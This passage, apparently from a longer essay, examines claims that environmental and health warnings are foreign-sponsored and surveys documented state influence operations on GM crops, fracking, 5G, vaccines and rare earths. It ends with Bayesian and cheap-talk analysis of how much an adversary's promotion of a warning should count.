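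The protesters also had their own motives. Opponents of the river project said it would affect 75 villages and flood 24 of them completely. Much of the report was about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and land, and only its section on coal had much to do with climate. According to the report, Greenpeace had helped form a network to "take down" 455 planned coal power stations. Greenpeace did campaign against coal, but Greenpeace India (2014) replied that it was independent and that the bureau had deliberately misunderstood its campaigns.

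The Indian government quickly told the central bank to hold foreign contributions until the home ministry had cleared them. In January 2015 the Delhi High Court ordered the government to release money it had blocked from reaching Greenpeace India. That same month, officials stopped a Greenpeace campaigner, Priya Pillai, from flying to London to speak to British members of parliament about a coal mine. The court later ruled against the travel ban too, but the government cancelled Greenpeace India's licence to receive foreign money in September 2015. A 2020 law barred groups from passing foreign grants on to one another. Amnesty closed its Indian operation that year after the authorities froze its bank accounts. In 2023 federal investigators opened a criminal case against the environmental lawyer Ritwick Dutta, alleging that he had used American money to obstruct coal projects.

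Russia began registering environmental groups as "foreign agents" in 2014. In 2023 it declared Greenpeace International and WWF "undesirable", so anyone who takes part in their work can be prosecuted.

### Brazil's deforestation figures

In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro aimed the accusation at his own government's scientists. The National Institute for Space Research (INPE) uses satellites to monitor the Amazon, where clearing and burning trees releases the carbon they store. In the summer of 2019 it published data showing that deforestation in June was 88 percent higher than a year earlier. Bolsonaro called the data a lie and accused INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, of serving "some NGO", according to Scientific American's *Brazil’s Sacked Space Director Speaks Out on Attacks on Science*. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports that he offered no proof. The government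 removed Galvão on 2 August.

Bolsonaro and his environment minister, Ricardo Salles, also complained that such information had done Brazil great harm abroad. According to DW, Salles told reporters that the government's concern was to say that INPE's figure was wrong, not to produce its own. The June figure was open to reasonable technical question because it came from a system that INPE designed to send quick alerts to inspectors, and clouds can delay its detections. But the ecologist Philip Fearnside, in *As Amazon deforestation in Brazil rises, Bolsonaro administration attacks the messenger* (2019), examined the officials' criticisms and found them flawed. INPE's slower and more precise annual survey, which it completed under a new director, later put the rise for the year to July 2019 at about 34 percent. The June alerts were a poor guide to the size of the annual increase, but deforestation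 had clearly risen.

Later in August, as INPE counted 84 percent more fires than in the same period of 2018, Bolsonaro blamed NGOs for the fires too. BBC News' *Brazil* (2019) notes that he had no evidence. In November, police in the state of Pará arrested four volunteer firefighters on suspicion of starting fires to attract donations. A judge released them within days, and the case later collapsed. The government had also dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and Germany paid for forest protection. Both countries suspended payments, and the fund approved no new projects until 2023.

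### Alberta follows the money

The Canadian province of Alberta made the most thorough attempt to prove foreign sponsorship. Its oil sands hold some of the world's largest oil reserves, and several pipeline projects had failed or stalled. In July 2019 the new premier, Jason Kenney, appointed an accountant, Steve Allan, to lead a public inquiry into "anti-Alberta energy campaigns". Kenney could cite American reports of Russian broadcasts against fracking, but Allan's inquiry dealt mainly with grants from American charitable foundations.

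Allan's report, released in October 2021, put foreign funding of Canadian environmental initiatives between 2003 and 2019 at C$1.28 billion, according to the Government of Alberta's *Public inquiry into anti-Alberta energy campaigns*. Of this, C$352 million stayed in the United States. Grants whose descriptions mentioned opposition to Alberta's resource development came to C$54.1 million, or about 4 percent of the total. The inquiry's auditors gave a range of C$37.5 million to C$58.9 million, and even the top figure averages less than C$3.5 million a year. Allan thought the real sums were higher but admitted he could not "trace with precision" what had reached the campaigns, Canada's National Observer reported.

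Charities that supported the oil sands also received at least C$26.7 million from abroad over the same period, according to CTV News' *Alberta inquiry finds no wrongdoing in anti-oilsands campaign despite foreign funds* (2021). Alberta's government had also given its own publicity office for the industry a budget of up to C$30 million a year. Two years at the full amount would exceed the total the inquiry found on the environmentalists' side over seventeen years.

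Allan wrote that he had not found "any suggestions of wrongdoing on the part of any individual or organization". According to The Narwhal, he could not establish that the campaigns had caused projects to fail, and he cited economic forces that had reduced investment. Energy minister Sonya Savage still called the groups "a pretty darn big cause". She may have been partly right, since the groups had set out to stop these projects and celebrated when companies cancelled them.

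Accounts differ on whether Allan cleared the groups of spreading misinformation. CTV News says he did. *More provincial oversight*, an analysis by the law firm Miller Thomson, says the government had narrowed his instructions and he read the new version as not requiring a finding either way. The law firm's account seems correct, because The Narwhal quotes Allan as writing that it was not his task to decide whether the opposition was misleading, and that his inquiry was "not an inquiry into the science of climate change".

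The inquiry had nevertheless paid for three background reports that relied heavily on doubts about climate science. One called climate change a "pretext" for overthrowing capitalism. Another, for which the inquiry paid US$50,000, came from a project of the Independent Petroleum Association of America, a foreign oil lobby, even though the inquiry was investigating foreign influence on Canadian energy. *Textbook Climate Denialism* (2021), law professor Martin Olszynski's submission to the inquiry, gave a simpler explanation for the campaigns. Oil from the sands causes some of the highest greenhouse gas emissions per barrel in the world, so people worried about the climate would single it out whoever paid them. Olszynski added that none of the provinces fighting the federal carbon price in court, including Alberta, had denied the threat of climate change.

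Canadian charities may legally accept foreign money, and Allan recommended that they disclose more about it. The accusation did more harm to the groups than the findings did. Some received threats after Kenney spoke of "disinformation and defamation" when he launched the inquiry, according to Environmental Defence Canada's *EDC et al Statement of Claim against Kenney*. Five groups sued him and the Alberta government, alleging that he had misrepresented what Allan found. Kenney argued that he had not identified them, because he had only linked to web pages that did. According to rabble.ca, Justice Avril Inglis of the Court of King's Bench rejected that defence in 2023, and the lawsuit went ahead.

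## Which states have been caught spreading fears about a rival's technology, and with what effect?

Alberta's inquiry traced foreign money mainly to private foundations. In other disputes since 2010, investigators have caught states or their supporters spreading fear of a rival's crops, gas, mines and vaccines, mostly online. They have good evidence of what these operations published but much less evidence that it changed anyone's mind, partly because this is hard to measure.

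### How researchers measure an operation

Researchers can most easily count how much material a state put out. They collect the articles on a website, or work from lists of accounts that a social media company has identified and closed. The number of people who saw the material is harder to establish, because only the company knows what appeared on each user's screen. Outsiders estimate it from follower counts, television ratings or volunteers who let researchers record what they see.

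Large reach figures can mislead. Facebook said in 2017 that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin that ran fake American accounts, might have reached 126 million people over about two years. But it also said that these posts made up about one in 23,000 items in users' news feeds.

Engagement (likes, replies and shares) shows that somebody reacted, but operators can have their own accounts like one another's posts, and people sometimes share posts to mock them. In 2020 the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed a six-step scale based on how far a story spreads. An operation is at the bottom if its posts stay within one community on one platform. It moves up if the story spreads to other platforms or if news media or celebrities repeat it, and it reaches the top if a government changes policy in response or the story includes a call for violence.

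To show that an operation changed opinions, researchers need to know what people thought before and after it, and what similar people who never saw the material thought. Someone who follows a Russian channel's reports on genetically modified crops may have distrusted those crops already. By the time an investigator discovers an operation, it is usually too late to ask people what they thought beforehand. The changes are also likely to be small. If researchers survey two separate groups once each, they need roughly 40,000 people per group to reliably detect a one-percentage-point shift in an opinion that half the public holds. Most studies therefore measure only reach or engagement, and some only count how much the operation published.

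### Russian state media on crops, gas and 5G

In 2018 the sociologist Shawn Dorius and the biologist Carolyn Lawrence-Dill of Iowa State University circulated a draft study comparing news about genetically modified organisms (GMOs) from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik with news from five American outlets. The Russian outlets had published 53 percent of the articles containing the word "GMO", according to the farming news service Agri-Pulse. RT alone accounted for 34 percent, while the Huffington Post had the largest American share at 18 percent (Futurism's *To Create Conflict, Russians Fuel GMO Debate* gives the full breakdown). American coverage was mixed, but the Russian articles were almost all negative.

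The 53 percent is a share of seven outlets' articles, and the sample left out national newspapers and the farming press, so it does not mean that Russia produced half of what Americans read on the subject. Many of the articles mentioned GMOs only in passing. One was about Facebook censoring a photograph of Denmark's Little Mermaid statue and mentioned anti-GMO content in its last paragraph.

Dorius said the evidence suggested an intentional campaign but did not prove one. Russia had a commercial motive, since it had banned GM crops and was promoting its own farm produce as clean. The Counter's *Not just elections?* notes that Russian operators argued both sides of other divisive issues, so the one-sided coverage of GMOs fits a commercial aim better than a wish to set Americans against each other. But RT presents itself as an alternative to the mainstream, and its editors might have chosen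 such stories because their audience liked them.

Dorius and Lawrence-Dill had not yet measured how many people read the articles. A later study, *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate*, used software to classify about 100,000 English-language articles and 1.7 million social media posts from 2018 to 2020, and found that both became more favourable to the technology. Some of the researchers worked for a group that promotes biotechnology. A Russian campaign may still have affected some readers, but the trend gives no sign that it turned the wider discussion against GM crops.

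Fears about GM crops were partly justified. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods, but it also found that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicide farmers used on some GM crops, and that this resistance had become a serious problem for agriculture.

Fracking releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. It made the United States a competitor to Gazprom, the Russian state gas company. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, included an annex on RT in *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). According to the annex, RT's anti-fracking programmes probably reflected Russian concern about Gazprom's profits. The only broadcast it cites on this point is from 5 October 2012. A footnote shows that a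 government research centre had published the annex that December, four years before the main report.

According to the annex, Russia spent $190 million a year distributing RT's programmes, but RT did not publish the actual size of its American audience. The main report says that US intelligence agencies do not analyse American public opinion, so ODNI had no estimate of how many viewers RT had turned against fracking.

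Some supporters of fracking took the annex as evidence that Russia was paying American environmental groups. DeSmog is a campaigning outlet, but it rightly objected in *Fracking Fans Use Intelligence Report to Revive Baseless Claim Russia Funds U.S. Anti-Fracking Movement* (2017) that hostile television coverage is not evidence of payments. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then NATO's secretary general, had made a similar accusation about European groups in 2014 without publishing any evidence.

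In March 2018 the Republican majority on the House Science Committee published a staff report based on data from social media companies. It counted 9,097 Russian posts about energy on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram between 2015 and 2017. The Internet Research Agency had 4,334 accounts on these platforms, an average of about two such posts per account over three years. Some posts opposed pipelines, while others attacked people who worried about the climate. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Response to Majority Staff Report* (2018), Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had seen the report only that morning but agreed that Russians had been trying to interfere across American society. The count does not show whether the posts delayed a pipeline or a well.

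The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2016 that fracking can contaminate drinking water in some circumstances, though it lacked the data to say how often. The hazard RT reported was therefore real, but the channel's owner had no interest in telling viewers how common it was.

There is less evidence about RT's coverage of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in May 2019 that RT America had broadcast its first alarming programme about 5G a year earlier and seven more reports since the start of 2019. The programmes linked 5G to brain cancer, infertility and autism, and Broad found blogs and websites repeating the claims. He suggested that Moscow wanted to slow American networks because Russia's were behind, but he inferred this from RT's output and Russia's interests.

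5G's radio waves carry too little energy to break chemical bonds. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, although most of the research it covered concerned older networks. In the spring of 2020 people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts after rumours that 5G caused or spread COVID-19. One early version of the rumour came from a Belgian family doctor, who had speculated about a connection in a newspaper interview that January. RT's earlier programmes may have made some of the arsonists more suspicious of 5G, but nobody has shown this.

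### Both sides of the vaccine argument

Russia's fake American accounts treated vaccines differently from how its news outlets treated GMOs. David Broniatowski and colleagues compared ordinary users' tweets from July 2014 to September 2017 with those of known trolls and automated accounts. George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018) summarises the results. According to MedCity News, the team identified the trolls from news organisations' published lists, including one of 2,752 accounts.

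The trolls tweeted about vaccines more often than average users did. Of 253 tweets with #VaccinateUS, a hashtag the Russian accounts had used, the researchers classed 43 percent as supporting vaccines, 38 percent as opposing them and 19 percent as neutral (MDedge's *Russian Twitter bots and trolls amplify vaccine controversy*). One tweet argued that compulsory vaccines violated religious freedom. Another, in favour of vaccination, said to let stupid people die of measles.

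Spam accounts, which distributed malware and unwanted advertising, were more consistently hostile to vaccines than the Russian trolls. They shared anti-vaccine messages 75 percent more than average users did, probably to attract clicks. Many suspicious anti-vaccine accounts therefore had no foreign government behind them.

Broniatowski said he could not tell what the trolls wanted and that the study was not designed to measure the effect on vaccination. He called #VaccinateUS "a failed campaign by Russian trolls", according to SBS's *Russian trolls 'used vaccination debate to sow discord'*. Real activists on both sides generally used other hashtags.

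A second team examined more than 2.8 million tweets that 2,689 Internet Research Agency accounts posted between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 1,968 took a side on vaccines, or about seven in every 10,000. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Polarizing Tweets by Russian Trolls on Vaccination Targeted Groups in 2016* reports that 17 percent of the accounts posing as Trump supporters mentioned vaccines, and more than half of their vaccine tweets were hostile to vaccines. Only 2 percent of the accounts posing as liberal opponents of Trump mentioned vaccines, and over a third of their vaccine tweets were favourable. The researchers concluded that the accounts gave opinions on vaccines partly to make their invented American identities seem credible.

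The best-known fear, that the measles vaccine causes autism, is false. Vaccines can, in rare cases, cause serious side effects. Whether a government should make them compulsory is a political question that the safety data alone cannot settle.

### Fake Texans and a rare-earth plant

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electric motors and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. In 2021 the US Department of Defense agreed to support a processing plant that the Australian company Lynas Rare Earths would build in Texas. A year later the cybersecurity company Mandiant found that a pro-China network of accounts it called DRAGONBRIDGE was trying to stir up opposition to the plant. Mandiant's *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (2022) names two other targets, Appia Rare Earths & Uranium of Canada and USA Rare Earth.

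The operators posed as Texans worried about their health and environment. SC Media's *China-aligned information ops target US, other rare earth mineral firms* describes how they used photographs of real protests against Lynas in Malaysia, and comments by American politicians about President Joe Biden's use of emergency powers to increase mineral production. Most posts were in English, with some in Chinese and Malay. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the network had previously tried to turn Malaysians against Lynas by writing about radioactivity and calling for a boycott.

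Mandiant showed that the accounts worked together and that their posts served Chinese interests, but not that Beijing ordered the campaign. In 2023 Meta offered more direct evidence of a link to the Chinese state when it connected the wider network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* reported that the operators failed to start protests in Texas. RANE, a political risk firm, judged the impact negligible in *A Beijing-Backed Information Campaign Targets the Western Rare Earth Industry* (2022). Lynas and Appia learned of the campaign from Mandiant, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022), and they would probably have noticed it themselves if the posts had caused serious trouble.

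Lynas later had difficulties in Texas, including a problem with waste water, and in 2025 it said it was uncertain whether it would build the plant. The company's explanations concerned permits, costs and contracts, so the outcome alone does not show that the Chinese accounts had an effect.

The environmental worry has a basis, because rare-earth ores often contain radioactive thorium and processing them leaves waste that needs secure storage. Malaysians also remembered a Japanese-owned plant at Bukit Merah, where residents blamed radioactive waste for leukaemia and birth defects. In 2011 experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Lynas's Malaysian plant met international safety standards, but they asked for a long-term waste plan, a request that real Texans could reasonably have made of the company too.

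### The Pentagon and Sinovac

Of the states caught spreading such fears, the United States ran the operation that could have done the most harm. In the spring of 2020 the US military began a covert campaign in the Philippines against Chinese medical aid, and later against Sinovac, the first COVID-19 vaccine available there. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers. It identifies at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched former military officials' descriptions. Most were created in the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". X removed the accounts after concluding from its own data that they were part of a coordinated campaign.

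The campaign also targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East with claims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. X traced more than 150 fake accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. A senior officer told Reuters that the military had not considered public health and had wanted to "drag China through the mud". At least six senior State Department officials had objected, and Facebook had warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The Biden White House ordered the campaign to stop in the spring of 2021, though some posts continued into the summer.

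The Pentagon later told the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness and made "some missteps", according to Reuters' *US admits to spreading anti-Sinovac propaganda in Philippines during Covid-19* (2024). But the Pentagon's spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters had cited, and would not say whether contractors were.

Doubts about Sinovac were reasonable in 2020, when nobody had finished testing it. In later trials, it prevented symptomatic illness less well than the main American vaccines but protected well against severe disease, and the World Health Organization approved it in June 2021. The company said it used no pork products, and many Islamic authorities permitted life-saving vaccines even if they contained gelatin. The military campaign continued after much of its message had become misleading or false.

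The campaign's effect on vaccination in the Philippines is hard to separate from other causes of the slow start. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail those who refused. But doses were scarce, and many Filipinos already distrusted China over the South China Sea. Trust in vaccines had also fallen before the pandemic, amid a national scandal over a dengue vaccine. In 2017 its maker warned that it could make dengue worse in people who had never had the disease. One survey found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018.

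The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether any died because of them, and Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that the impact was impossible to measure. Some deaths are plausible, since the posts discouraged people from taking the main vaccine they could get, but follower counts are not enough to estimate how many.

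### Studies that measured opinions or behaviour

Two studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency did measure opinions, though about politics rather than technology. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 American Twitter users twice in late 2017, a month apart, and checked which of them had interacted with the agency's accounts. They found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans to surveys taken during the 2016 election campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and greater exposure did not predict a meaningful change in attitudes or voting. Neither study could rule out small effects.

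Experiments more often find that messages persuade people, because researchers make sure participants see them. Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed British and American adults false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the share still saying so fell about six percentage points more than in a group that saw accurate information. Participants answered immediately after seeing the claims, and the study doesn't show how many people would have come across them on their own or skipped an injection weeks later.

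A scandal in Pakistan offers better evidence about behaviour. In July 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the story to discredit vaccines in general. Their message was unusually easy to believe because the CIA's deception was real. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared children old enough to have had their vaccines before the news with younger ones, in districts with stronger and weaker support for Islamist parties. Vaccination fell by a further 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation of additional support, a typical gap between districts.

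Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that had begun using a language model to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The result shows that operators can increase output cheaply without making it less persuasive, but the researchers did not measure how many of the site's actual readers changed their minds.

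### Why operators use existing fears

The fears in these cases were older than the operations. Malaysians were protesting against Lynas a decade before the fake Texans appeared. The American documentary *Gasland* had made fracking notorious in 2010, and more than 180 scientists and doctors asked the European Union to halt 5G in September 2017, eight months before RT's first programme on its dangers. Soviet operators had similarly amplified existing fears about fallout and nuclear winter. The evidence in these cases is much stronger that states amplified fears than that they created them, although operators also added falsehoods of their own.

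Exploiting an existing fear takes less work than creating one. DRAGONBRIDGE's operators could use photographs of a real crowd and quotations from real politicians instead of fabricating evidence that a reporter might expose. They also didn't have to persuade anyone that radioactive waste was dangerous, only that a particular plant would produce it nearby.

A false identity is also more convincing when it shares people's everyday worries, such as insurance costs, than when it posts only about Russian foreign policy. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation Shared by Conservative and Liberal Russian Trolls on Twitter* found that the trolls discussed topics ranging from weight loss to abortion and health insurance, and that conservative and liberal trolls emphasised different ones.

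True stories can be more useful than false ones for spreading fear because more people will repeat them. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2024) combined experiments with data on what Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They estimated that accurate or unchecked posts that encouraged doubt about COVID-19 vaccines reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as posts that fact-checkers had marked as false. The false posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. The most viewed story not marked as false was a newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that officials were investigating. It had nearly 55 million views, and a foreign operator could have reposted it unchanged.

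## Does a warning's usefulness to an adversary count against its truth?

An adversary can use a true story as easily as a false one, so finding a warning in its broadcasts does not settle whether the danger is real. It is harder to say whether the broadcasts are any evidence about the danger. Logicians object to any inference from who benefits from a claim to whether it is true. But people who have to rely on someone else's word can reasonably ask why that person is speaking, and a simple probability calculation shows how much the answer should matter.

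### The objection from logic

Someone who rejects a claim because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. A related mistake, the circumstantial ad hominem, is to dismiss an argument because the person making it has an interest in the conclusion. Whether the guidance units in the missile example fail in the cold doesn't depend on who wrote the letter, so the minister would commit both fallacies if he concluded from the enemy's wish to see the units withdrawn that they work.

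The British writer C. S. Lewis named this habit "Bulverism" in an essay of the 1940s, excerpted by Futility Closet (2023). He imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had a large bank balance. To find out whether this was wishful thinking, someone would have to check the sum rather than examine his psychology. Asking what had led him astray would make sense only if the sum was wrong. Ezekiel Bulver, a character Lewis invented, skipped that check. At the age of five, he heard his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that nobody needs to refute an opponent.

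### When a motive matters

Lewis's example works because anyone with the accounts can repeat the sum. Suppose instead that a man asks for a loan, claims to have a large balance and refuses to show his accounts. The lender has only his word, and would be foolish to ignore the man's obvious reason to exaggerate.

The lender is weighing testimony, whereas Lewis was talking about a calculation. Even textbooks that list the ad hominem as a fallacy allow for this difference. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*, for example, accepts that a witness's trustworthiness is relevant to the value of their testimony. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner treat the source's reliability as part of what makes an argument strong, and point out that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments don't address it.

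The engineer's letter contains both kinds of material. The minister's staff can read her test log and put the units back in the cold chamber, but they cannot so easily check her statement that nobody tampered with the units, or her professional judgement that the fault is probably widespread. Her honesty matters on those points, so proof that the enemy pays her would matter too.

### Orwell's change of mind

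George Orwell made the accusation and later retracted it. In Partisan Review's *London Letter* (1942), he wrote that there was no real answer to the charge that pacifism was objectively pro-Fascist. By "objectively" he meant that the pacifists' intentions made no difference. When several pacifists protested, he replied in *War and Pacifism* (1942) that the charge was "elementary common sense", because anyone who hampers one side's war effort helps the other.

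One critic had objected that, by this reasoning, a German pacifist would be objectively pro-British. Orwell agreed, and said this was why Germany and Japan banned pacifism at home while encouraging it in Britain and America. He said the Germans even ran a fake "freedom" radio station whose propaganda was indistinguishable from that of the Peace Pledge Union, a British pacifist organisation.

Orwell was therefore making a benefit claim and an amplification claim, both relevant to the pacifists' demand that Britain stop fighting. But he then said he was less interested in the theory of pacifism than in the psychology of pacifists, who he thought tended to become fascinated by Nazi power.

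By June 1944 Orwell had grown suspicious of a similar phrase, "playing into the hands of". In *As I Please*, his column for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, he called it a charm "to silence uncomfortable truths" (Orwell, 1944). He still thought the charge was often true. A writer who told the truth about the London slums was liable to hear it repeated on Nazi radio a week later, but Orwell asked whether writers should therefore pretend there were no slums. During the Spanish Civil War, he wrote, left-wing newspapers had avoided discussing the quarrels on their own side for fear of helping the *Daily Mail*. He thought this silence may have denied the *Mail* a few horror stories, but the left failed to learn some important lessons as a result.

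Orwell withdrew the accusation that December, in a column reprinted by the blog Student Activism (2010). He admitted that he had more than once called pacifists objective helpers of the Nazis. He did not deny that pacifism obstructed the war effort, but he thought it dishonest to treat motives as irrelevant. People who began by saying that an opponent "objectively" helped Hitler, he argued, usually ended by accusing that opponent of conscious treachery.

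Orwell also thought that accusing all pacifists of being pro-Nazi made people's behaviour harder to predict. Suppose a German agent approaches a pacifist who has access to military secrets. A pacifist who secretly favours the Nazis will hand them over, and one who doesn't will refuse. Orwell believed that a few pacifists were secretly pro-Nazi, and that accusing all of them made those few harder to find.

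Orwell wanted people to pay more attention to motives when predicting what a particular person would do. This is compatible with Lewis's advice, which was about judging whether a belief is true. When the minister has to decide whether to trust the engineer's word, he needs to consider the engineer's motives.

### What a possibly planted warning is worth

Suppose experience with similar missiles gives a 10 percent chance of a dangerous fault before the engineer writes. An honest engineer would send a warning 90 percent of the time if the fault were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Among 1,000 such missiles, 100 would have the fault, and their engineers would send 90 warnings. The other 900 would also produce 90 warnings, all false alarms. Half of the 180 warnings would be correct, so an honest letter should raise the minister's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10 to 50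 percent.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The minister started with odds of 1 to 9 that the fault was real, and multiplying those odds by 9 makes them even.

The calculation changes if there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy controls the engineer and would have made her write the letter whatever her tests showed. The probability of a letter is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.93, if the fault is real, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.37, if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.5, and after reading the letter the minister should put the probability of a fault at about 22 percent. Suspicion well short of proof can therefore make a warning much weaker evidence, mainly by making a false alarm more probable.

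If the minister knows for certain that the enemy planted the letter, he knows it would have arrived whether or not the missile was faulty. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and his belief that the missile is faulty returns to 10 percent. It falls no lower, because exposing the plot removes the letter as evidence of a fault without providing any evidence that the missile is safe.

The 30 percent in the calculation is the chance of enemy control before any letter arrives. In this example, an honest engineer writes only 18 percent of the time and a controlled one always writes, so a letter raises the chance of enemy control to about 70 percent. If investigators instead arrive at 30 percent after considering all the evidence, including the letter, the minister should put the chance of the fault at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50, or 38 percent. An accuser who mistakes this second kind of figure for the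 first will make the warning seem weaker than it is.

The calculation assumes that a planted message is unrelated to the truth. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare several ways of modelling an untrustworthy source. In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable witness answers at random, as the controlled engineer in effect does. Erik Olsson's model also allows for a witness who tends to say what is false, and only a source like that could push the minister's belief below 10 percent.

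### When enemy promotion is evidence

Suppose next that the minister is sure the engineer is honest, so he puts the chance of a fault at 50 percent. Enemy radio then reads out her letter. Whether the broadcast should change his estimate depends on how likely the enemy is to broadcast a true warning compared with a false one. The invented figures below show how much the answer can vary.

| What the enemy does | Chance of a broadcast if the fault is real | Chance of a broadcast if it is not | Belief after a broadcast | Belief after silence |
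|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats any embarrassing report | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps quiet about real faults | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Wants real faults fixed because they threaten it too | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

An enemy will often repeat whatever is embarrassing, because it usually knows no more about the missile than anyone else who has read the letter. Propagandists who cannot tell true warnings from false ones cannot favour the false ones. They may prefer reports that seem true, because those are harder to refute.

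An enemy's promotion of a warning is evidence against it only if the enemy knows the facts and would rather its rival did not act on them. A missile that fails in winter endangers only the troops who fire it. If enemy spies had discovered such a fault, their government would have good reason to say nothing and let the troops find out in battle. A noisy campaign against the missile would therefore suggest that it works.

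If a broadcast makes a minister less confident that the fault exists, the absence of one must make him more confident. He cannot consistently treat both as signs of a trick, though Stalin came close to doing so with British warnings and British silence in 1941.

The argument weakens when the danger would reach the enemy too, and the enemy's promotion can even become evidence that the warning is true. Fallout from American nuclear tests also fell on the Soviet Union, so if fallout was dangerous, the Soviet government had an added reason to want the tests stopped. An enemy might still spread a false warning about a shared danger, hoping that only its rival would stop. Whether promotion is evidence for or against the warning depends on how much the enemy would gain from that and how much it would lose in the disaster.

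The enemy's own precautions may reveal more than its broadcasts, because it has to give something up to take them. But a government that takes none may simply be reckless. The fallout from nuclear tests was real even though the Soviet Union kept testing bombs in the open air while it campaigned against American tests.

Two ministers could hear the same broadcast and revise their estimates of the danger in opposite directions, one to 20 percent and the other to 67 percent, because they disagree about how the enemy chooses what to broadcast. Henderson and Gebharter use a probability model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* to show that people who start with different views of a source's reliability can grow further apart on the same evidence. This can happen even if their existing opinions about the danger do not affect how they treat the evidence. The two ministers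 would do better to argue about what the enemy knows and wants than to accuse each other of bias.

### Cheap talk

The enemy can choose its words with the minister's likely reaction in mind, whereas the discussion so far has treated its habits as fixed. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both, though they want somewhat different decisions. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies. The receiver generally learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

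A simple version of the model in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), can be worked out by hand. Suppose the fault's severity can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The minister wants a response that matches the severity. The engineer is honest about her aims but more cautious, and wants a response 10 points stronger. If the minister believed her exact figures, she would be tempted to add 10 to each. He would learn to subtract 10, she would add more, and the exact figures would soon be meaningless.

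A cruder report can still be credible. The engineer calls the fault "minor" if its severity is below 30 and "serious" if it is above. The minister responds at the average severity of the range she reports, either 15 or 65. At a severity of exactly 30 she wants a response of 40, which is midway between the two, so she has no preference between them. She prefers the weaker response below 30 and the stronger one above it, so she never gains by lying. If she wanted a response only 5 points stronger than he did, she could credibly distinguish three ranges. If she wanted a response at least 25 points stronger, he could learn nothing from her.

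Wolitzky's notes show that when anything that helps one side hurts the other equally, the receiver does no better than if the message were meaningless. The enemy's word alone should therefore leave the minister at his original 10 percent. Believing the opposite of whatever enemy radio says would work only until the enemy noticed and started urging the opposite of what it wanted. Similarly, the enemy's silence about real faults would be informative only until the enemy realised that the minister was paying attention to it.

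Rivals rarely have completely opposed interests. Both may want to avoid an accidental war or an epidemic, and even a hostile government's private message about such a danger can be informative. How informative it is depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap on that danger, even if they are bitter enemies on everything else.

Someone who always wants the same outcome can also give useful information by comparing options. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller knows what each of two goods is worth to a buyer and cares only about selling one, no matter which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. In the same way, a campaigner who would welcome any delay to the missile might be trusted to say which of two faults is worse, since the worse fault makes the stronger case for delay. An enemy that hoped to fight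 against the missile would have a reason to point to the less serious fault.

### Evidence that anyone can check

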